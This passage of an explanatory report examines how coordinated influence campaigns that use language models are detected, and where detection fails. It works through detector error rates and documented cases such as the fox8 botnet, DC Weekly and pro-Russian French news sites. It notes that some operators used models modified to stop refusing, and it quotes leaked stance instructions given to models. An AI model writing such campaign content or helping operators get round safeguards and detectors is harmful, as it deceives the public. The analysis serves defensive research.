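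Campaigns that repeated their message less often were much harder to find. The semantic detector's AUC was still 0.94 for reworded messages and 0.87 for persona messages, but an analyst who checked the ten highest-scoring channels would have found at most one campaign channel. With an AUC of 0.94, about 6% of genuine channels outrank a typical campaign channel. That is about 12 of the 195 genuine channels, enough to fill the top ten.

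Antonakaki and Ioannidis also set the threshold low enough to catch 80% of the campaign channels and counted the genuine channels that also scored above it. For campaigns that posted their message four times a day, the semantic detector flagged at most 0.3% of genuine channels. For the persona campaign that posted less often, it flagged 16.6%.

Those errors varied between groups of channels. The detector flagged 30% of the channels labelled "alternative geopolitics", 29% of those that compile open-source intelligence and 27% of those aligned with Iran. It flagged 16% of pro-Russian channels, 2% of Palestinian or Arab ones and no Israeli ones, but in a crisis period word matching flagged 62.5% of Israeli channels. These percentages are rough because some groups were very small, with only eight Israeli channels. Channels that relay the same news agencies can resemble each other without coordinating,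 and a detector sensitive enough to catch quiet campaigns will flag many of them.

The invented campaigns also differ from real ones. All of their channels were new, and a single model wrote both their messages and their cover posts. Real operators may use older accounts, human writers or several models.

### When the background is also machine-written

The same detectors failed when a model also wrote the genuine-looking posts. TeleTwin includes a simulation in which Qwen2.5-72B posts as 100 real channels, using each channel's description, eight of its posts and a feed of recent messages. The simulation also replays real messages from 20 official and state-run channels.

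In this setting, the semantic detector's AUC for planted campaigns was between 0.57 and 0.61. To catch 80% of the campaign channels, it also had to flag 62 to 72 of the 120 other channels. It performed poorly mainly because the simulated channels were similar to each other. With no campaign present, their median coordination score was 6.1, compared with 0.14 for the real channels they imitated. Campaign channels also published more cover posts in this test, which diluted their message.

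The model produced many posts with nearly the same meaning even though it had a different persona for every channel. This agrees with the persona experiments in which simulated people were less varied than real ones. Part of the similarity probably arose because all the simulated channels were reacting to the same official messages in the feed.

Antonakaki and Ioannidis raise the possibility that real platforms could become more like the simulation if genuine users increasingly write with models. But the simulation is an extreme case because one model generates the posts for all 100 channels, while real users choose different models, edit the results and often write without a model.

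Successful persuasion also made detection harder, because content alone can't distinguish a member of a campaign from someone it has convinced. In the simulation, some ordinary channels read a campaign's posts and then published their own versions of the claim. In each of two runs with reworded messages, 15 channels did so, and the detector wrongly flagged 11 of them.

### Personalised text, one post at a time

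Other detectors classify individual texts as human-written or machine-written, without comparing accounts. Text that imitates a particular person or community could be harder for these detectors to catch, but the evidence is limited and somewhat mixed.

*Measuring Generative AI Content in Political Campaigns* (2026) lists a finding by the research group Epoch AI that detectors rarely flag human writing but sometimes miss model output that imitates real authors. A study in *PNAS Nexus* tested many AI-written rewordings of the same false message. ScienceBlog's *AI Makes Lies Look Like the Truth* reports that these rewordings escaped detection tools and made readers more likely to think that a claim had wide support. Rewording a message doesn't necessarily involve imitating anyone.

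TeleTwin's imitations were easier to recognise. A classifier that used short sequences of characters separated simulated posts from real posts by the same channels with an AUC of 0.96. It had an advantage over a general-purpose detector because it had trained on output from the same simulation.

Subject matter could also have helped the classifier, since about half of the simulated posts concerned the conflicts, compared with about a quarter of the real ones. When the researchers tried to separate real posts from other real posts published a few months earlier, the AUC was 0.66. Changes in the news can therefore make two sets of human posts distinguishable, but with an AUC far below 0.96.

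The two kinds of detector can fail independently. A personalised post may pass as human on its own but make the same claim as 50 others. Conversely, a post correctly identified as machine-written may come from one person who used a chatbot rather than from a coordinated campaign.

### Combining posts by user, topic and time

*Tracing artificial campaigns in social media streams*, published in *PLOS ONE* in November 2026, combines the two approaches. It first uses a detector to estimate whether each message is machine-written, then adds up the results by user, topic and period. A cluster of suspected posts on a new topic may reveal a campaign that would be missed by looking at each post separately.

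To test this, the study inserted GPT-written messages into real streams of posts. RoBERTa, an older language model often adapted for classification, was the best of the message detectors tested. The combined method found clear patterns in the invented campaigns. In posts about the 2024 US presidential election, it found rising amounts of machine-written content and coordinated activity across users, periods and emerging topics.

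One flag is weak evidence against an account, but counting flags across many posts can help. Suppose, for example, that a detector wrongly flags 5% of human posts and correctly flags 60% of machine-written ones. If the errors are independent, someone who writes 20 posts by hand has only about a 0.3% chance of receiving five or more flags, while an account with 20 machine-written posts will almost always receive that many.

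In practice, a detector's errors on one person's posts are correlated. If it mistakes that person's formal style for a machine's, it will probably do so repeatedly, and combining results across posts would then make the mistaken conclusion look more certain. Someone who uses a writing assistant for every post will also collect many correct flags without taking part in a campaign.

The election results have the same problem because nobody can confirm who wrote most of the posts. The increase may include posts by ordinary people who began using chatbots. The findings from the invented campaigns are more reliable because the researchers knew which messages they had inserted.

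### Auditing a large collection of political posts

In *The Algorithmic Caricature*, Gunjan, Benabderrahmane and Rahwan (2026) compared whole collections of posts rather than judging individual posts or accounts. They gathered 1,222,470 posts about nine events, including the Covid-19 pandemic, two US presidential elections and a war between the US and Iran. They then had ChatGPT write 566,936 posts about the same events. Some prompts included a political role or stance, while others described only the event.

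The synthetic posts varied much less in length:

| Measure | Collected posts | Synthetic posts |
|---|---|---|
| Mean length in words | 32.2 | 23.1 |
| Standard deviation of length | 55.9 | 11.3 |
| Median length in words | 23 | 21 |
| Range covered by the middle half, in words | 26 | 15 |
| Mean sentiment, from −1 to 1 | 0.02 | −0.22 |
| Standard deviation of sentiment | 0.52 | 0.46 |

The standard deviation of length was five times as large for the collected posts as for the synthetic ones, but a minority of very long posts accounts for much of that difference. The middle half of the lengths spanned a 42% narrower range in the synthetic posts. Among posts about the pandemic, the 2020 Black Lives Matter protests and the end of *Roe v. Wade*, the standard deviation was only 1.3 to 1.8 times as large for the collected posts.

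The difference in sentiment was smaller and less consistent. Gunjan and colleagues write that sentiment varied less in the synthetic posts for all nine events, but in their figures for the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021 it varied more, with a standard deviation of 0.44 for the synthetic posts and 0.41 for the collected ones.

A detector based on hostile language would need a separate baseline for each event. Synthetic posts about the 2024 election had a higher average toxicity score than the collected posts (0.31 against 0.08), but those about the Black Lives Matter protests had a lower one (0.002 against 0.154).

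Gunjan and colleagues call their work an audit rather than a detector. The collected posts may include some from bots and coordinated accounts, so they aren't a verified human sample. The researchers also removed duplicates from the synthetic posts, which hides some of the repetition that a campaign might produce.

The audit compares sets of posts that are either all synthetic or all collected, but a small synthetic campaign among collected posts would barely change the overall spread. Replacing 5% of the collected posts with synthetic ones would lower the standard deviation of length only from 55.9 to about 54.6. To find the campaign, an analyst would have to divide the posts by account, topic or period.

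### Replies that change the subject

*Using LLMs to identify discourse derailment as a potential cue for disinformation* (Krykoniuk, Hopkin-King and Roberts, 2026), by linguists at Cardiff and Sheffield, studies comments that pull a conversation towards another, often more divisive topic. Measuring similarity between accounts could miss this tactic, because an operator could use unrelated comments to derail a hundred different conversations. The linguists' earlier paper, *Developing a discourse space for analysing online discourse*, set out a way to describe how commenters relate their messages to each other.

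Linguists labelled more than 1,600 comments on BBC News videos for 25 features. Of the comments that derailed a discussion, 65% contained a leap in logic, 36% introduced an irrelevant issue and 20% included a personal attack, according to News Arena's *Beat AI disinformation easily now* (2026).

To detect such comments automatically, the linguists had a language model write several relevant replies to the same message, then measured how far the real reply was from the generated ones. Models tend to give conventional answers, so the generated replies serve as a standard for what a typical reply would say. A large distance suggests that the commenter has changed the subject.

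The system correctly identified derailing comments about 77% of the time, roughly twice as well as methods based on the sentiment of individual words and close to the level of agreement between human researchers. However, people often wander off topic for innocent reasons, and the 77% figure doesn't measure how many of their comments the system would flag. The linguists suggest using the system as an early warning for human moderators. It can't show that accounts are coordinated, since it examines one exchange at a time.

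### How rare campaigns affect the results

If campaign accounts are rare, most of the accounts a detector flags can be genuine even if it makes few errors. On a hypothetical platform, 400 of one million accounts belong to a campaign, and a detector catches 80% of them but wrongly flags 0.3% of genuine accounts. Those two rates match TeleTwin's results for campaigns that repeated their message often.

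| Accounts | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Campaign | 320 | 80 | 400 |
| Genuine | 2,999 | 996,601 | 999,600 |
| **Total** | 3,319 | 996,681 | 1,000,000 |

Only 320 of the 3,319 flagged accounts belong to the campaign, so fewer than 10% of the flags are right. In general, if a share $\pi$ of accounts belongs to a campaign, the share of flags that are correct, called precision, is

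$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi r}{\pi r + (1-\pi)f}$$

Here $r$ is the recall, the share of campaign accounts caught, and $f$ is the false-positive rate, the share of genuine accounts flagged. At the same recall, the false-positive rate would have to fall to about one in 28,000 for 90% of flagged accounts to be campaign accounts.

TeleTwin can't establish a rate that low. It has at most 195 genuine channels, so one mistake in a test gives a rate of about 0.5%. The true rate for a large population might be much higher than 0.3%, or it might be 0.03%, in which case just over half of the flags in the example would be right.

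Limiting the search to one topic can improve precision considerably. If all 400 campaign accounts are among 10,000 accounts discussing a proposed wealth tax, the same detector would flag 320 campaign accounts and about 29 genuine ones, so 92% of its flags would be correct. But people discussing the same proposal resemble each other more than random users do, so the false-positive rate would probably rise. At a false-positive rate of 16.6%, as in TeleTwin's quieter persona campaign, precision would fall to about 17%.

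A narrower search also makes it easier to notice that a group exists at all. Iannucci and colleagues measure the strength of coordination, $\mu$, by how far the average score of a coordinated pair exceeds that of an independent pair. One simple test adds up the scores of every pair of accounts. With $n$ accounts, of which $k$ are coordinated, they put its threshold at

$$\mu = \frac{\sqrt{2n(n-1)}}{k(k-1)}$$

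The threshold strength is about 8.9 for 400 accounts among a million and about 0.09 for 400 among 10,000. Searching every possible group of 400 could work in the larger population at a strength of about 0.28, but no computer could complete the search. The simple test also shows only that some coordination is present, and identifying the accounts is at least as hard.

### Genuine people who post alike

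Supporters of a cause often use the same slogans and arguments because they follow the same leaders, newspapers and campaign websites. As with the one-sided essays in the *New York Times* debates, a fair test compares suspected accounts with those of genuine users who hold the same opinion and are discussing the same event.

The choice of baseline can overturn a finding. Iannucci and colleagues cite a study that added ordinary accounts as a control group to data on state-backed operations, after which there was no longer any statistical evidence that different states had coordinated with each other.

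Form letters are a harder case for a detector, because the texts may be identical and the coordination is real. Suppose a nurses' union drafts a message about hospital funding and 2,000 members post it under their own names. Every measure of similarity would flag the posts, and so would a check of timing if the members all posted after the same email. Unlike fake accounts, each of these accounts belongs to a real person who chose to send the message, but the text doesn't show this.

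People who use the same writing assistant can produce similar posts without coordinating. If a hundred people independently ask the same chatbot to argue for a wealth tax, they may all receive the same two or three reasons. None of these detection tests included a group of independent people known to use the same assistant, so nobody has measured how often a detector would mistake such a group for a campaign.

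Other evidence can sometimes distinguish these cases. People who discovered a cause on their own will usually have posted about other things for years, and they won't keep appearing together on unrelated topics. A review of 62 papers, described in a Weizenbaum Institute report, identified the effort a campaign puts into disguise as a clue to what the people behind it have to lose. A union sending form letters has no reason to hide its role. But a lack of disguise doesn't prove good faith, because some manipulative campaigns also post identical messages from many accounts with little attempt to hide it.

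## What documented campaigns show

Investigators of a real campaign have to work out which accounts belong to it from whatever evidence the operators left behind, whereas researchers who plant an invented campaign in real data already know. In the best-documented cases, leaked messages, shared links and account details helped more than similarity between posts.

### Repeated wording, repeated claims and leaked text

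Similar posts can share wording or, like the reworded posts about a wealth tax, only a claim. Shared wording suggests a common source, although that source could be a newspaper that both writers read. A shared claim is weaker evidence because genuine supporters also make the same arguments.

A post might also end with "Note: the tone favours the tax, as requested", which the model wrote for the operator and the operator published by mistake. Leaked text like this is good evidence that a model wrote the post, and it may reveal part of the prompt. But it doesn't show how similar the operator's other posts are. People also share chatbot messages on purpose, so such text isn't always a leak.

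### A botnet exposed by refusals

*Anatomy of an AI-powered malicious social botnet* (Yang and Menczer, 2023) describes fox8, a network of 1,140 automated Twitter accounts that mostly promoted cryptocurrency. ChatGPT then often refused forbidden requests with a stock message containing the words "as an AI language model", and some automated accounts posted the refusal. A search for the phrase over almost seven months found 12,226 tweets from 9,112 accounts. Yang and Menczer checked 100 of these accounts by hand and judged that 76 probably belonged to people sharing ChatGPT's output.

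Several of the others linked to the same three suspicious websites. The researchers had used leaked text to narrow the search, and they then identified the network by picking out every account in the results that linked to any of the three sites, which gave the 1,140 accounts.

The accounts' behaviour supported this. They followed each other in a dense and unusually even pattern, and any two of them were about 12 times as likely to have exchanged replies as two other accounts from the same search. Yang and Menczer didn't measure how similar the accounts' posts were.

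Tools that judge one text or one account at a time did badly. GPTZero, a commercial detector, gave nearly all the tweets a score close to zero. OpenAI's classifier did better on a test set with equal numbers of bots and people, but it labelled 815 of 1,986 randomly chosen accounts as bots. The researchers checked the 250 highest-scoring accounts by hand and found only a few that looked suspicious.

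The search could only find accounts that had posted the phrase. Accounts in the network had posted such messages about once each, so the same operator probably ran other accounts that never posted one. The leaked messages are also a skewed sample of the prompts. About 81% of the messages were refusals to write harmful content, and harmless requests seldom trigger refusals, so the botnet's other posts may have been much milder.

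Yang and Menczer expected later operators to filter out refusal phrases or use models without safeguards. Some operators do appear to have switched to models that don't refuse, but their texts still revealed the use of a language model in other ways.

### DC Weekly before and after AI

DC Weekly posed as an American news site. In December 2023 the BBC, working with Clemson University's Media Forensics Hub, exposed it as part of a Russian operation that spread invented stories, including one about yachts supposedly bought by Ukraine's president. In *Generative propaganda*, Wack, Ehrett and colleagues (2025) studied 22,889 of its articles from April to November 2023, during which the site began using a language model.

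Until 20 September, the site copied articles word for word from a few other outlets, mainly the Gateway Pundit and the Russian broadcaster RT. After that date, the model reworded the articles, so searching for a snippet of one found no match. Wack and colleagues could still match many articles to a source because both appeared on the same day with the same claims, quotations and images.

Leaked notes in a few articles helped date the change and showed that the operators had specified a stance. One note described the article's tone as "critical of the US position backing the war in Ukraine". Another described its article as favouring Republicans and Donald Trump. Other notes contained importance scores for source articles, so the operators apparently used a model to choose stories as well as rewrite them. After the change, the site published 2.4 times as many articles a day as in its busier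 months before it.

The study also reports that topics became more varied. Its main measure reflects the variety of topics within each article, not how much the articles differed from each other, so the result doesn't necessarily contradict the idea that a stance prompt narrows output. Wack and colleagues used a topic model, a statistical method that describes each article as a mixture of topics, in this case 28. The average entropy of these mixtures rose from 0.29 to 0.45.

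The rise in average entropy at DC Weekly means that a typical article mixed more topics. The site as a whole may or may not have covered more. A site that published 28 articles, each entirely about a different topic, would have an average entropy of 0, while a site that published the same article 28 times, with its text split evenly between two topics, would score 0.69. The researchers also fitted a separate topic model to each period, so the 28 topics may differ between periods.

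A second analysis used a classifier to score articles from June and October on four subjects:

| Subject | June, before AI | October, with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Guns | 0.29 | 0.69 |
| Crime | 0.61 | 0.83 |
| US domestic news | 0.57 | 0.39 |
| International news | 0.70 | 0.83 |

If these average confidence scores roughly match the share of articles on each subject, the site became more uniform in whether its articles mention crime. The chance that two articles differ on this fell from 48% to 28%. The war that began on 7 October explains some of the shift, but mentions of guns and crime still rose after the researchers adjusted for coverage of Israel and Ukraine.

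The site changed its sources when it changed its method. With a model to translate articles and add the desired slant, the operators could use Fox News and a range of Russian state media instead of a few partisan sites. Any wider coverage may therefore come from the source articles, much as varied aspects widened the range of generated YouTube comments. The earlier articles were also copied human writing, so the comparison isn't between two sets of model output.

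Wack and colleagues acknowledge that other changes behind the scenes could have contributed. Dolan (2025) reports in *Russian propaganda campaign used AI to scale output without sacrificing credibility* that Wack also said the results don't apply to campaigns run in other contexts.

### Fake French news sites

In *Propaganda Forensics*, Icard, Vuichard and colleagues (2026) analysed 2,646 French articles from 84 websites that imitated news outlets. They didn't investigate who ran the sites. The attribution to Storm-1516, a pro-Russian influence operation, and its website network CopyCop comes from VIGINUM, the French agency that tracks foreign digital interference, and Insikt Group, the research arm of the security company Recorded Future.

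This case may not be independent of DC Weekly. After the BBC's report, similar sites appeared, posing as news outlets in other American cities. Wack and colleagues cite an Insikt Group report on CopyCop as evidence that these sites used AI.

Icard and colleagues used a language model to search the French articles for leaked text. It flagged 238 articles, or 9%, spread over 50 of the 84 sites:

- 115 contained comments on the task, such as a note that the original article did not mention President Macron.
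- 81 claimed an identity or expertise, often that of an expert with more than 30 years' experience. Most of these were on one website.
- 42 contained stray English.

The counts are approximate because nobody checked the model's decisions against human labels. Some of the English may not come from a language model. One example, an invitation to subscribe to new posts by email, could easily be part of a website template.

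The most informative leak was a checklist at the top of one article, in which the model had marked off ten instructions. They included rewriting the source in French, making it different while keeping its essence, and leaving out the names of other media. The model was also told to condemn Macron, Ukraine's president and Ukraine's military leadership, and to write positively about Vladimir Putin. The prompt therefore set several stances at once. The instruction to make the text different meant different from the source article, not from the model's other articles.

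The researchers also measured repeated wording. After they removed duplicates, nearly 10% of the campaign's articles shared more than half of their sentences with another article, compared with 2.5% of 2,385 human-written articles on similar subjects from the Ouest-France press group.

Article length may account for part of the gap. The median campaign article had 14 sentences and the median press article had 18, so eight shared sentences would be more than half of the campaign article but less than half of the press article. Operators may also have reused finished text on several sites, or a model may have rewritten the same source twice in almost the same words. Counting shared sentences doesn't show which happened, and the stance isn't necessarily the cause in either case.

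The articles also differed from the press in style. On average, 11% of their sentences contained a quotation, compared with 32% in the press articles, which fits the instruction to omit other media. Their language was also more subjective, as expected from instructions to condemn people. But the two sets differ in authorship, purpose and publisher at once, as Icard and colleagues point out, and human propagandists might quote just as little.

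Insikt Group had named three likely models, all from Meta's Llama 3 family, two of them modified to stop them refusing requests. Icard and colleagues tested this by having seven models rewrite the campaign's articles and the press articles, since models tend to edit machine-written text less than human text. All three suspected models changed the campaign's articles less. So did Mistral, which Insikt Group hadn't suspected, and a model based on it. The difference was largest for Mistral. The result is compatible with the campaign having used Llama 3 but doesn't identify it as the source.

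### Reworded replies on X

Alethea's *PromptPasta* (2025) describes at least 400 accounts on X that mostly supported the second Trump administration. Alethea sells a platform for detecting networks of such accounts, and the document ends with an invitation to request a demonstration. The company therefore has a commercial interest in presenting campaigns as a growing problem that is hard to detect.

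The title combines "prompt" with "copypasta", internet slang for text that people copy and paste repeatedly. According to Alethea, the operator of this network instead used a model to produce slightly different versions of the same message. Replies about the White House press secretary, Karoline Leavitt, repeatedly called her "honest" and "transparent" in sentences that otherwise varied.

This is a recognisable form of within-condition repetition, in which the claim and a few key words stay the same. Alethea supports it with selected examples but gives no similarity score or comparison with genuine supporters of the administration. The summary also lists identical replies among the signs of coordination, but there is no count of them.

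Other evidence for coordination is stronger. Most of the accounts were created in batches on the same dates, which didn't correspond to any major event. Many used stolen profile pictures, and a few shared the same picture. The accounts posted only replies, often 5 to 15 minutes after the original post, and were active mainly during weekday working hours in the eastern United States. Alethea says its platform detected the coordination mainly from account details and posting behaviour, and that the varied wording made it harder to find the rest of the network.

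One account also posted what looked like a model's error message. Alethea's staff tried several models and got exactly the same message from Gemini 2.5 Flash, though not every time. This match is reasonable evidence that the operator used Gemini for some posts. The staff also asked Gemini about the message, and its reply was that the text sounded like a Google model. That reply adds very little evidence, because models can't reliably recognise their own output.

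Many posts began with phrases such as "As a conservative" or identified the writer as an Arizona Republican. These phrases could come from persona prompts, or from a single instruction to sound like a Trump supporter. The accounts' stances also varied. In July 2025, when the Justice Department said it would not release a "client list" of the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein, some accounts in a cluster of about 140 defended the decision and others criticized it. Some accounts had both praised and attacked the broadcaster Rachel Maddow.

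Alethea attributes the contradictions to models picking up opinions from news and social media instead of following a script. The operator could also have requested both sides, or the model could have matched the tone of the post it was answering. Sneer Review, an earlier Chinese operation that used ChatGPT, posted both praise and criticism of the dismantling of the US Agency for International Development, according to GBH (2025). A detector that looks only for accounts repeating one opinion could miss half of such a campaign.

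### Operations that used ChatGPT

A company that runs a model can sometimes see the prompts a campaign's operators write, which outside investigators usually can't. OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, published in October 2026, covers a Russian and an Iranian operation whose ChatGPT accounts the company had banned.

The Russian operators used ChatGPT mainly to write internal reports for an unknown superior (Bot Mutiny, *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations*, 2026). In most cases, OpenAI didn't see them use its models to create campaign content. They used a fake persona to run a supposed research centre in Latin America. Much of what the centre published appeared to be original research by local employees who didn't know about the Russian connection (Antoniuk, *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence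 ops that used ChatGPT*, 2026). Measuring the similarity of those publications would reveal nothing about language models, even though the operation used one regularly.

The Iranian operators used ChatGPT to refine long English articles about the conflict between the US and Iran, and to write to editors under seven invented names. OpenAI found almost 100 articles published or syndicated under those names. The operators also generated batches of social media comments, which drew little engagement. Bot Mutiny describes evidence from the operators' use of ChatGPT and from matching news stories and bylines. It mentions no comparison of wording between the texts in either operation.

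Bulk comments are closer to the texts in the stance and persona experiments. In one earlier case, OpenAI found a network that had posted thousands of comments on TikTok and Facebook, most of which received no reply, like or share. In another, OpenAI describes operators who posed as US-based Chinese immigrants, workers, students, mothers, clerks and investors while promoting a shared political line. This resembles an experiment with many personas and one stance. A researcher would need the full set of comments, sorted by persona, to learn whether the personas changed the arguments or only the introductions.

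### Why these cases can't measure the effect of a stance prompt

As in the controlled experiments on a fixed stance, a test would need output from one model on the same material, with and without the stance instruction. None of the campaigns provides this:

| Campaign | Model | Prompt | Source material |
|---|---|---|---|
| fox8 | ChatGPT, for at least some posts | Partly inferred from refusals | Varied, including other users' tweets |
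| DC Weekly | GPT-3, according to a leaked note | Fragments in leaked notes | Identified for many articles |
| French news sites | Possibly Llama 3 or Mistral | One leaked checklist | Mostly unidentified |
| X replies | Possibly Gemini | Unknown | The posts that the accounts answered |
| Iranian articles | ChatGPT, possibly with others | Not public in full | Unknown |

Even when a campaign is known to have used a particular model, that model may not have written all of its text. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that operators may use different models at different stages of their work. Leaked notes suggest that nobody read those particular articles before publication, but someone may have rewritten others.

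Leaked instructions make a partial reconstruction possible. A researcher could take the source articles that Wack and colleagues identified and have a model rewrite each one with and without the leaked instructions on political stance. For the French sites, the test could keep the checklist's instructions about language and format but drop those about Macron, Ukraine and Putin. Comparing the two sets would show how the stance changes that model's output, but not how the operators selected or edited the results. Neither study included such a test.

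Investigators see only the campaigns they catch, so even a larger collection of known campaigns could misrepresent how common repetitive text is. Suppose 50 campaigns use repetitive text and 50 use varied text, and investigators catch 30 of the first kind and 5 of the second. Repetitive campaigns would make up 86% of the 35 known campaigns, although they are half of all campaigns.

The way investigators search biases which campaigns they find. They are more likely to find repetitive campaigns if they look for similar posts. Searching for leaked text instead tends to catch careless operators, whose posts may or may not be repetitive. Yang and Menczer called fox8 "likely the tip of the iceberg" because this kind of search misses more careful operators. OpenAI has exposed 30 covert influence operations in two and a half years, but it can't easily find those that use only other companies' models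 or run an open model on their own computers.
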